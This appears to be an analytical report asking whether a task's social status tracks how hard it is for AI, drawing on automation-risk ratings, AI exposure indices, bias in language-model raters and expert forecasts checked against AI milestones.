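What computers can do may also affect a task's status. If people stop admiring tasks once computers can do them, the tasks they still admire will be the ones computers can't do. Status will then look like a better guide to what is hard for AI than it was before computers could do those tasks.

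The historian Lorraine Daston has traced how calculation lost its prestige. Some eighteenth-century philosophers treated it as a model for all good reasoning. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used a factory-style division of labour to produce enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and between 60 and 80 people who needed little more than addition and subtraction did the sums. In the nineteenth century, people came to see calculation as mindless drudgery.

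In Daston's account, calculation lost status before machines were good enough to take it over, because different people began doing the work. Prony had divided it into steps so small that low-paid workers could manage them, which also encouraged Charles Babbage to think that an engine could. Low status was a good clue that a machine could do the sums, because both resulted from this division of the work.

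AI researchers have complained for decades about something similar, which they call the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, describes how each time a computer learned to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't real thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Newell noticed the same habit. In the 1940s, sceptics denied that machines could have purposes, and in the 1950s they denied that machines could have intelligence. In the 1960s, after programs had begun to solve problems, some said that machines could never really learn.

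Shannon predicted in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. After Deep Blue played Kasparov, many people did the second. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

Thinking less of chess after a computer wins can be reasonable. If a program that can only search beats the world champion, people have learned something about what chess requires. Hofstadter said that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, and compared the computer's way of playing to flying without flapping one's wings. He had lowered his opinion of what chess requires, but not of the people who are good at it. Surveys of status mostly measure opinions of the people.

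Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in *The AI Effect* (2023). They had some participants read about advances in AI and others read about trees, then asked everyone how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think AI lacks, such as morality and personality. This supports the view that people change their idea of what makes us human when machines advance. But the study didn't measure which attributes people respect. A person can think that morality is the essence of humanity and still be more impressed by a chess grandmaster than by a kind neighbour.

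If tasks lose status once machines can do them, that loss will distort any measurement of how well status predicts AI difficulty. Suppose two admired tasks have a status of 8, two humble ones have a status of 3, and machines have mastered one of each. Two pairs of tasks differ in both status and AI difficulty. The higher-status task is harder for AI in one pair and easier in the other, so the cue validity is 0.5. If each mastered task then loses 2 points of status, the admired tasks are at 8 and 6 and the humble ones at 3 and 1. Four pairs now differ in both, and the higher-status task is harder in three of them. Cue validity has risen to 0.75, although the machines' abilities have not changed.

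Researchers can avoid this problem by using status ratings from before the machines arrived. The date of the ratings probably matters little for occupations, because prestige rankings have barely changed since the American survey of 1947, when hardly anyone had seen a computer. A job such as accounting continues after machines take over the arithmetic. Single tasks such as mental arithmetic may have lost much more status, but the old surveys covered jobs, so evidence of how much people admired fast mental arithmetic in 1947 will have to come from novels, school reports and newspapers.

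## Do expert ratings of automation risk follow status?

Expert ratings follow status only loosely. The best-known ratings, from 2013, put well-paid jobs at much lower risk than badly paid jobs, but a job's routineness explains its rating better than its status does. Most newer ratings put well-paid jobs nearer the top of the ranking, largely because researchers now ask a different question. If experts also judge by status, studies that check lay beliefs against expert opinion, as *Predicting the Future of Work* presumably did, will miss part of the error in those beliefs.

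These studies nearly always compare their ratings with pay or schooling rather than prestige. Both are fair stand-ins, though schooling also reflects human difficulty.

### Seventy jobs and an algorithm

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated 702 US occupations and concluded that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers began by reading the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs. They marked an occupation 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1.

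An algorithm then extended these labels to the full list. O\*NET scores occupations on what they require of workers, and Frey and Osborne picked nine requirements that they thought would make a job hard to automate, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The algorithm learned how the labels varied with these scores and gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. An occupation with scores like a loan officer's, which the researchers had labelled automatable, would get a probability near 1, and one with scores like a dentist's would be near 0. Frey and Osborne counted any probability of 0.7 or more as high risk.

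The probabilities were much lower for jobs with higher pay and more schooling, as they would be if the researchers had judged by status. But the 70 labels fit that explanation badly. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, list them by type of work, which gives these totals:

| Type of work | Labelled automatable | Labelled not automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 13 | 24 |
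| Routine office and sales work | 9 | 0 |
| Routine manual work, such as assembly and driving | 10 | 1 |
| Food, cleaning and personal services | 5 | 8 |

The researchers labelled 38 percent of food, cleaning and personal service jobs automatable, about the same as for managers, professionals and technicians (35 percent). If they had judged by status, the service jobs would have been among those they labelled automatable most often. They thought machines couldn't replace maids, waiters, hairdressers or childcare workers, but could replace accountants, surveyors and insurance underwriters. They labelled nearly all the routine jobs automatable, whether in an office or a factory.

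Status better explains the labels of closely related jobs. The researchers labelled paralegals, judicial law clerks, civil engineering technicians and fast-food cooks automatable, but not lawyers, judges, civil engineers or head chefs. However, the senior jobs take longer to learn and involve more negotiation or original work, which Frey and Osborne had reasons to think would be hard for computers. The researchers also chose the 70 occupations because they felt sure about them, so the pattern may not hold for other jobs.

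Frey and Osborne warned that researchers who label jobs by hand can subconsciously rig the data to fit their beliefs. They hoped to reduce this risk by labelling only the jobs they were confident about. That excludes wild guesses, but not prejudices that all the labellers share. Someone who thinks chief executives are irreplaceable because they are impressive will confidently label the job as safe from automation.

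Status could also affect ratings when researchers check whether their results look plausible. Frey and Osborne mention earlier attempts to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad, using only O\*NET data. These rankings placed lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move and data entry clerks among the hardest, which Frey and Osborne reasonably called questionable. But if researchers reject a method whenever it ranks judges where they don't expect them, they will eventually settle on one whose results follow status.

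### The puzzle of dexterity

Frey and Osborne argued that dexterity is hard for robots, yet Coelli and Borland found that jobs requiring more of it had higher probabilities of automation in Frey and Osborne's estimates. At first, this looks like good evidence for the status heuristic. It is as if Frey and Osborne believed in theory that manual work was hard for machines, but didn't apply that belief when they looked at actual manual jobs.

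The explanation is probably more mundane. Jobs that require dexterity tend to require little persuasion or originality, and the algorithm gave such jobs a high probability of automation. Coelli and Borland fitted a simpler model to the 70 labels, taking account of all nine requirements at once. They found that jobs needing more manual dexterity were less likely to be labelled automatable, but jobs needing more finger dexterity were more likely to be, so the labels don't fit the theory neatly either.

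The assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines may have affected the scores more than status did. O\*NET's scale for manual dexterity has screwing in a light bulb near the bottom, packing oranges into crates quickly in the middle and open-heart surgery near the top, which roughly matches how hard people find these tasks. Frey and Osborne took the scale to show how much dexterity a machine would need, but the order of difficulty might be different for a robot.

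### When well-paid jobs moved up the list

Most later studies estimate exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, but their methods differ widely. Michael Webb (2019) compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers judge which human abilities were related to areas of AI progress, then looked up which jobs use those abilities. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without making the work worse.

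Epoch AI reviewed these and other measures, and gives examples of jobs near each end:

| Measure | More automatable or exposed | Less automatable or exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, hand sewers, insurance underwriters | Recreational therapists, emergency management directors |
| Webb | Chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators | Animal caretakers, food preparation workers, college instructors |
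| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counsellors, actuaries, financial examiners | Dancers, fitness trainers, masons |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Mathematicians, accountants, journalists | Athletes, agricultural equipment operators |

All the AI-specific measures that Epoch AI compared gave managers and professionals higher scores than older measures of automation did, but they otherwise agreed little with one another. The two most similar were an earlier version of Felten's measure and one that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues based on a 23-item checklist of what makes work suitable for machine learning. Each explained only 8 percent of the variation in the other.

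The link between exposure and pay is clearer in recent measures. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared six measures with median salaries and found that exposure rose with salary in the latest four, most strongly in Felten's. Brynjolfsson's measure had no relationship with salary. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) split workers into five groups by the typical pay in their occupation and found that exposure rose with pay on all the measures it compared.

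*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found that occupations with higher exposure also scored lower for dullness, dirtiness and danger. About half of this link came from differences between broad job families, such as office work and construction, but the rest remained among jobs within the same family.

The change appears even when the list of jobs stays the same. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) took 417 occupations and averaged the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. It then compared this average with Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities and Eloundou's 2023 exposure scores. Along the line of best fit for the 2013 figures, the average falls from about 70 percent for jobs with no risk to 53 percent for jobs certain to be automatable. For the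 2023 figures, it rises slightly, from 60 percent for jobs with no exposure to 64 percent for fully exposed ones.

The link came closer to disappearing than to fully reversing. The 2013 figures explained 27 percent of the variation in satisfaction and meaning, while the 2023 figures explained 1 percent. Satisfaction and meaning are also different from status.

### Did experts correct a bias?

In 2013 experts expected machines to take low-status jobs, and ten years later they no longer did, but researchers had changed the question in between. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines of any kind could do everything in a job, while Eloundou and colleagues asked how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. The change in ratings therefore doesn't show that experts got over a prejudice.

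Exposure ratings and Frey and Osborne's ratings can rank the same two jobs in opposite orders and both be correct at the same time. Suppose a lawyer has 20 equally important tasks and a car park attendant has three. A language model could halve the time that 15 of the lawyer's tasks take, but it can't help the attendant. A barrier and a ticket machine could do all three of the attendant's tasks. The lawyer's exposure is 75 percent and the attendant's is zero, but in Frey and Osborne's exercise the lawyer would get a 0 and the attendant a 1.

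Eloundou's method also gives physical work a low score by definition. A rater could think cleaning is trivially easy for a robot and still correctly give it an exposure of zero, because a chatbot can't clean. The low scores for manual jobs therefore don't show that experts now recognize how hard those jobs are for machines.

The dates also suggest that the results depend on what each study asked. In 2019, a team led by Paul Duckworth published a survey of 156 experts about which tasks machines could already do, and the results resembled the older measures. Felten's first measure, published in 2018, covered only AI and gave managers and professionals fairly high scores. The two studies' results for well-paid work differed even though they were published a year apart, years before ChatGPT, so new technology can't be the whole explanation.

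Still, the technology has changed a great deal. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative jobs in the next few decades, and observed that even sophisticated chat programs had failed to pass for human. Someone answering their question in 2026 would have good reason to be less sure that writers and fashion designers are safe from automation. Asking a new panel of experts the 2013 question, with the same 70 job descriptions, would show how much of the change in ratings comes from progress in AI.

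So there may have been little bias to correct. The 2013 researchers didn't consistently judge by status, and the change of question alone could have moved well-paid jobs up the list. The newer ratings also don't show that raters now ignore status. Exposure includes being helped by AI, so a rater who associates successful professionals with new technology might score their jobs higher. Status would then raise exposure scores for prestigious jobs, whereas the status heuristic would lower them.

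A high exposure score also doesn't reliably indicate that a job will disappear. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares a management consultant, who does seven or eight different kinds of work, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. The consultant is more exposed to AI, but the truck driver's job may be at greater risk. If AI takes over the consultant's slides and data analysis, the consultant can spend more time with clients and may become more valuable. If AI takes over driving, the truck driver has little left to do.

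### What happened to the jobs

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. Jobs rated certain to be automatable grew about 6.6 percentage points less than jobs rated certain not to be. Once they allowed for whether jobs were routine or manual, the gap fell to 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other three types of work grew by 11 or 12 percent. Economists had already been classifying jobs by how routine they were for a decade before the 2013 ratings, and the ratings had no detectable predictive value beyond that.

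Jobs at high risk still grew by about 7 percent overall. Personal care aides, who were in the high-risk group, nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. The low status of care work could lead experts to underestimate how hard it is for machines. But demand for carers can grow regardless of what machines can do, and Frey and Osborne said that they were estimating what technology could replace, not forecasting employment. Five years is also a short time over which to judge a prediction about the next decade or two.

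*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) provides a more direct check, using 1,505 expert reports from 1999 to 2019 on how automated 832 types of US job were. Pay, employment and two measures of vulnerability to automation predicted about 15 percent of the variation in reported automation. According to Epoch AI, such measures were no longer informative once researchers added simple facts about the job, such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work.

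Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson's own account of the study, reports that the kinds of jobs more likely to be automated did not change over those twenty years. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at occupations often cited as at risk and similarly found little support, in employment since 1999 or projections to 2029, for the idea that job losses were accelerating.

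All of this evidence is about older technology. Some early signs suggest that exposure scores predict where people use language models and other new AI tools. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that the share of workers who reported using AI software at work rose from 18 percent in late 2023 to 25 percent in the first half of 2024, with increases only in the more exposed jobs. But using AI is different from being replaced by it, and Hartley and colleagues found no significant response in job postings or layoffs in the most exposed occupations.

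AI has also helped workers in jobs of very different status. Epoch AI describes a study in which an AI assistant made customer support agents 14 percent more productive, and another in which management consultants developed product ideas 25 percent faster with GPT-4. When the consultants used it for a business problem that the researchers had chosen because AI would struggle with it, they got the right answer 19 percent less often. A single score for consulting as an occupation would hide this difference between tasks.

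None of these checks shows whether the errors in expert ratings follow status. The 2013 probabilities and American prestige scores are both public, but to find out, researchers would also need a good measure of what machines can now do in each job.

### Housework and childcare

Ratings of occupations leave out unpaid work at home, which takes up about 43 percent of the time working-age people in the UK spend on work and study. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan to estimate how much of the time people now spend on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The experts then saw a summary of everyone's answers, with some written explanations, and could revise their own.

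On average, the experts thought 39 percent of the time spent on housework and care could be automated within ten years. The figure was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care. Grocery shopping was highest, at 59 percent, and physical childcare lowest, at 21 percent. Individual experts' averages across all the tasks ranged from 9 to 72 percent, even after most had revised their answers.

Experts didn't expect AI to take over most of these chores, which suggests they weren't assuming that low-status work is easy for machines. The order of the tasks doesn't look like a status ranking either. Experts thought that 40 percent of the time spent teaching a child could be automated, almost twice as much as for physical childcare. Teaching is probably more respected than physical childcare, so experts judging by status should have rated it harder to automate.

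The low estimates for care partly reflect what people would accept. The experts were told to consider only technical feasibility, but most of their written explanations for why care would be hard to automate were about other things, such as privacy, children's development or whether parents would trust a machine. One expert called care the last thing society would accept as suitable for automation. The experts may therefore have rated childcare as hard for AI partly because they thought it too important to hand over.

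The estimates also varied with the experts' country, gender and line of work. Experts in the UK expected 42 percent of the time to be automatable within ten years, compared with 36 percent in Japan. British men gave the highest estimates, at 46 percent, while British women said 38 percent. In Japan, women said 37.5 percent and men 35 percent. Experts in corporate research and start-ups gave lower estimates (35 percent) than academics (40 percent) or people on the business side (42 percent).

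Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men, many of whom do almost no housework, saw little demand for expensive household machines. This explanation is tentative because the groups were small and the experts were not a random sample. But it goes against a simple version of the status heuristic, in which the people who do the least housework respect it least and so expect machines to do it easily.

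More broadly, the study criticizes researchers for treating the 2013 labels as facts, when they were the opinions of one group of machine-learning specialists. Many later studies reused those labels, so any bias in them would have spread. A more varied panel would help if different kinds of experts make different mistakes, but not if nearly everyone respects judges more than cleaners.

### Language models as raters

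Researchers increasingly use language models to rate jobs, because O\*NET lists too many tasks for a few experts to read. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three models score the same 17,951 tasks with the same instructions. The models ruled out a similar share of tasks as physically infeasible, but one gave the remaining tasks an average score of about 60, compared with 52 from the other two.

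These ratings also reach the public. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a dashboard of exposure scores as a weekend project, using a language model to rate how digital each job was. It went viral, and many people took it as a forecast of which jobs would disappear, despite a notice on the website that it wasn't one.

Language models have learned which jobs people respect. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) had GPT-4 rate the prestige of 580 occupations as an average UK resident would, 50 times each, and found a correlation of 0.92 with a survey of real UK residents. The largest differences were mostly for new digital jobs, which GPT-4 tended to overrate, and for illegal or unusual ones. It gave people who train chatbots to converse an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 33 from humans. It gave lifeguards 45, compared with 57 from humans,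 and its response included the point that the job doesn't usually require an advanced degree.

That shows a model can reproduce a prestige ranking when asked for one. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether prestige affects a model's answers about AI when the prompt doesn't mention prestige. They gave GPT-4o unfinished sentences about the occupation most likely to benefit from AI, or most likely to be replaced by it, and recorded the probability of each job as the next word. For example, "physician" would get a positive score if its probability were 2 percent in the sentences about benefit and 0.5 percent in those about replacement, because it would be four times as likely in the sentences about benefit.

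Across 65 occupations, these scores correlated with prestige at 0.71. GPT-4o associated physicians, professors and psychologists with benefiting from AI, and cleaners, cooks and drivers with being replaced. But prestigious jobs also take more schooling, and the correlation doesn't separate schooling from status. The sentences also weren't about how well AI could do the work. A hospital might give its doctors an AI assistant because their time is expensive, even if AI could do most of a doctor's job.

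The wording of the question seems to make a large difference to models too. GPT-4o linked cleaners with replacement, but physical work like cleaning gets a low exposure score under Eloundou's instructions, which GPT-4 applied much as human raters did. Stereotypes may affect a model's answer less when it rates one task at a time against a definition than when it completes a sentence about a job.

Status could still affect the scores, especially if the model sees the job title next to the task. Suppose the task is "check documents for errors", and the model gives it a score of 60 for a clerk but 45 for a lawyer. The lawyer's work might be harder, since errors in a contract can be subtle. But the model may also have learned from millions of articles that lawyers do difficult work. A bias of a few points on each task would add up to a visible difference between occupations. The lawyer could also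 score higher than the clerk, because the model associates prestigious jobs with benefiting from AI.

Checking a model's scores against human ratings won't reveal a bias that the humans share. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) used a model to rate jobs on criteria drawn from Moravec's paradox, found that exposure largely rose with wages, and took the scores' similarity to human ratings as validation. Adding more raters won't remove a shared bias either. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the general point that combining many people's judgements cancels out their individual errors, but not a bias they have in common. Different language models learn from much of the same text, so they may be even more alike than people are.

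No published study seems to show that status changes the exposure scores that language models give. Researchers could easily test this by having a model score the same tasks with the real job title, with a title of higher or lower status, and with no title. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar method for salaries, changing only whether a job's title was related to AI. All 11 models erred more in favour of AI jobs. On average, they overestimated pay by 11 percent for AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for closely matched non-AI jobs. This bias favours AI rather than prestige, but it is a good reason to hide the job title before asking a model to score a task.

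## Do forecasters' errors about AI line up with status?

Forecasters' biggest errors about AI roughly line up with status. They expected famous mathematics to take AI decades longer than it did, and they expected robots to be folding laundry years ago. But only a few forecasts are old enough to check, and the errors would look much the same if forecasters had judged tasks by how hard humans find them.

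### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

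| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Its score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought success was least likely on the Olympiad, the most prestigious of the four, and most likely on the reading test. Status predicts this, but so does how hard the tasks are for people, since most adults can answer questions about a story and hardly any could win an Olympiad medal.

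The probabilities also depend on how well AI happened to do. If it had scored a little lower on the reading test, the same forecasters would have looked less surprised, even with identical forecasts. All four tasks are also tests that people take at a desk, so the tournament can't show whether forecasters overestimate AI at low-status work.

If people judge what AI can do by a task's status, those who know less about AI should do so more. Superforecasters should then have been more doubtful than domain experts, especially about the Olympiad. The probability they gave AI of succeeding there was about a quarter of the experts', but the gap was almost as wide for MMLU, which includes subjects such as high-school geography.

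Neither the superforecasters nor the domain experts were pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

### When AI researchers expected each task

The tournament covered only a few AI tasks, but surveys of AI researchers cover many more, including some physical ones. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and got a few dozen answers on each of 32 milestones. Some researchers gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible by each of three set dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.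 Their forecast for a task is the date when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

Researchers generally expected AI to become capable of prestigious work later. They thought it would be able to do a truck driver's job by 2027, a retail salesperson's by 2031 and a surgeon's by 2053. This order fits the status heuristic, though surgeons also train for much longer than truck drivers.

AI researchers' forecasts for their own job are harder to explain by status. Those who had studied in North America expected AI to be able to do surgery in 41 years and AI research in 124. The figures were 46 and 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, and 31 and 109 among those who had studied in Asia. Surgeons rank near the top in prestige in the United States, so status can't explain why researchers expected AI research to take two or three times as long. Either they were protecting their own job, as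 other workers seem to do, or they knew more about what it involves.

The same thing happened in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over. Computer and mathematical work was the most common kind of answer, with 91 mentions, followed by science with 77. Healthcare got 56 and management 49.

Researchers also didn't always expect AI to master low-status work first. In 2023 they thought AI was 17 years away from being able to wire a new house, but less than ten from being able to write a bestselling novel. Novelists probably have more prestige than electricians, so a forecaster who went by status would have expected the wiring first. Of the 39 tasks in that survey, only three had later dates than wiring: writing a good machine-learning paper (19 years), proving theorems fit for top journals (22)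 and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27).

### Ten milestones

The heuristic predicts that people will forecast later dates for higher-status tasks. It also predicts that AI should have achieved high-status tasks earlier than forecast and low-status ones later. The table tests this second prediction on ten milestones. A task has high status if people win academic or literary honours for it, and low status if it is a routine part of an hourly-paid job or a game or toy for children and casual players. All other tasks have middle status. The first forecast in the table comes from the 2023 survey and the rest come from the 2016 survey.

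| Milestone | Status | Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | High | 2050 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 24 years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | High | 2050 | Reached in 2025 | 25 years early |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | High | 2049 | No known case | Undecided |
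| Write a good high-school history essay | Middle | 2026 | Reached in 2023 | 3 years early |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | Middle | 2024 | Reached in 2021 | 3 years early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Middle | 2020 | Reached in 2019 | Slightly early |
| Transcribe noisy speech in various accents | Low | 2024 | Reached in 2022 | 2 years early |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | Low | 2019 | Not reached by 2023 | Late |
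| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Low | 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but apparently not that fast | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with an unspecialised robot | Low | 2024 | No known case | Late |

The dates for the tasks AI reached by 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the writer Scott Alexander graded all 32 milestones that year. They are not in much dispute, except for the history essay. Rethink Priorities graded the milestones separately in February 2023 and decided that AI could not yet write the essay, because the best evidence showed ChatGPT getting poor marks. On the 2024 Putnam, DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120, and the best human scored 90.

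The first row needs more explanation. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey gave as examples. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean proof-checking community certified it the next day. In September, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had helped solve another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

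Strictly, this doesn't meet the milestone, which was to solve such a problem "without more input from humans", because Alpöge guided Claude's approach. But the forecast would start to look too optimistic only if AI still hadn't done this alone by 2050.

Robots have improved too, mostly in tidier places than homes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success in a proof of concept. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Even if a robot somewhere matched a shop worker at folding this year, that was about four years later than researchers expected.

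### Why the table is weak evidence

The table gives only weak support to the status heuristic, because only six tasks have a result. Of these, both high-status tasks came early, and three of the four low-status tasks came late. If the three late results were assigned at random among the six tasks, all three would be low-status tasks one time in five.

The table also makes high-status tasks look early for a reason unrelated to status. This would happen even if forecasters were equally likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about any task. By the end of 2026, a task they forecast for 2022 can already be late, but one they forecast for 2050 can only be early or undecided. Since researchers gave prestigious tasks the later dates, the only errors that could have shown up so far for those tasks are early arrivals.

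The size of the errors in mathematics is more informative. Rethink Priorities reports that, among researchers who were asked to name years, the median forecast gave AI only a 10 percent chance of matching the best Putnam students by 2031. AI did it in 2025. An error that large would be unusual if the forecasts had been well calibrated, but the two mathematical milestones depend on much the same progress, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

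Researchers seem to have noticed this error. Alexander compared the 2016 answers with those from a repeat of the survey in 2022. The expected date for publishable theorems had moved from 2066 to 2037, for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027 and for a bestseller from 2046 to 2032. No other milestone moved earlier by more than four years, and laundry moved later by more than five. The big corrections were all to prestigious tasks, but those tasks also had the most distant dates, and a date like 2021 had little room to move earlier.

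The smaller errors in the table mean very little because the forecasts are so rough. Alexander reports that researchers predicted the history essay for 2023, the year it happened, while Grace and colleagues give 2026. The figures differ because the question was worded in more than one way, and Alexander used only the answers from people who were asked for a year.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the 2023 question about retail salespeople to show how much forecasts depend on the way the question is asked. Of the researchers asked for the chance that AI could do the job by 2043, half said 50 percent or more. When others were asked for the year with a 50 percent chance, about 85 percent named 2043 or earlier. Researchers also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers about 2043 ranging from a 30 percent to a 90 percent chance.

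Even if the pattern is real, something other than status could explain it. Of the nine tasks with a result, all but transcription fit the rule that low-status tasks come late, but all but Angry Birds also fit the rule that physical tasks come late. Rethink Priorities saw the same split across all 32 milestones, with writing and coding arriving earlier than forecast and robotics and games later.

A prestigious physical task such as surgery would help to separate the two rules, but the forecast date for surgery is 2053. If surgical robots come much sooner, status will look like the better explanation. If they come late, the forecast was probably wrong because researchers underestimate how hard physical work is.

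### Radiologists and drivers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a famous mistake in the opposite direction. In 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now," and predicted that AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are doctors, so someone judging by status would have expected AI to take a long time to replace them. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, often with AI as an assistant. Hinton has since said that his prediction was too broad and that he meant only image analysis.

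Hinton's forecast is only one person's, and people remember it because it was bold and wrong. He also knew a lot about image recognition and didn't need a shortcut like status. But his forecast shows that looking at what a machine would have to compute can also lead to large errors if the forecaster considers only part of the job.

Predictions about self-driving cars were also far too optimistic. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the following year, which didn't happen. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but people still do most professional driving. These predictions are often cited as evidence that forecasters overrate AI. They also fit the status heuristic, which predicts that people will expect machines to master low-status work such as driving too soon.

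But together, the two cases suggest a simpler explanation. Reading scans and driving both depend on vision, and computer vision had improved greatly in the years just before 2016. That progress may have made forecasters too optimistic about AI in both jobs.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better when they had recent scores to work from. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted the best scores AI would reach on five tests by the end of 2025.

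| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer chores) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

The status heuristic predicts that people will underestimate AI most at prestigious tasks. These forecasters were almost exactly right about advanced mathematics and machine-learning research, but they underestimated AI at chores such as adding page numbers to a document. Their forecasts for cybersecurity were also too low, partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

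These respondents may be unusual, since half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They also had little reason to consider how impressive mathematics is, because the survey gave them the current scores and many extended the trend. Researchers who were asked in 2023 about famous open problems in mathematics had no such trend to extend. If forecasters do judge by status, they probably do it for distant tasks that AI has barely attempted.

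### Other explanations for the errors

Much of the error looks like a general failure to expect fast progress. Alexander found that AI had reached nine of the 2022 survey's milestones by 2023, all earlier than researchers had predicted. For eight of them, researchers had put the chance of success that soon at less than 10 percent. AI had already reached some of the nine when the survey went out. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Most of the nine were fairly ordinary tasks, such as answering questions that anyone could look up, so prestige doesn't seem to explain why researchers were too cautious.

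Alexander suggests that researchers mostly gave numbers that sounded reasonable. In both surveys, they put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away, and hard ones about fifty years away. This worked well in 2016, because AI reached many of the middling tasks about six years later. Researchers gave similar answers in 2022, but by then the same tasks were months away or already done. If Alexander is right, status could have made some tasks sound hard, but so could experience of their difficulty. "Prove a new theorem" sounds hard to anyone who has struggled with mathematics, whatever they think of mathematicians.

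General caution can't fully explain the errors, since laundry and LEGO came later than forecast. The 2016 forecasts also show that researchers had some idea which tasks would come first. Rethink Priorities gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which worsened to 0.31 when it shuffled them at random among the milestones. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In the 2022 survey, however, the correlation between the expected order and the actual one was only 0.1 to 0.2.

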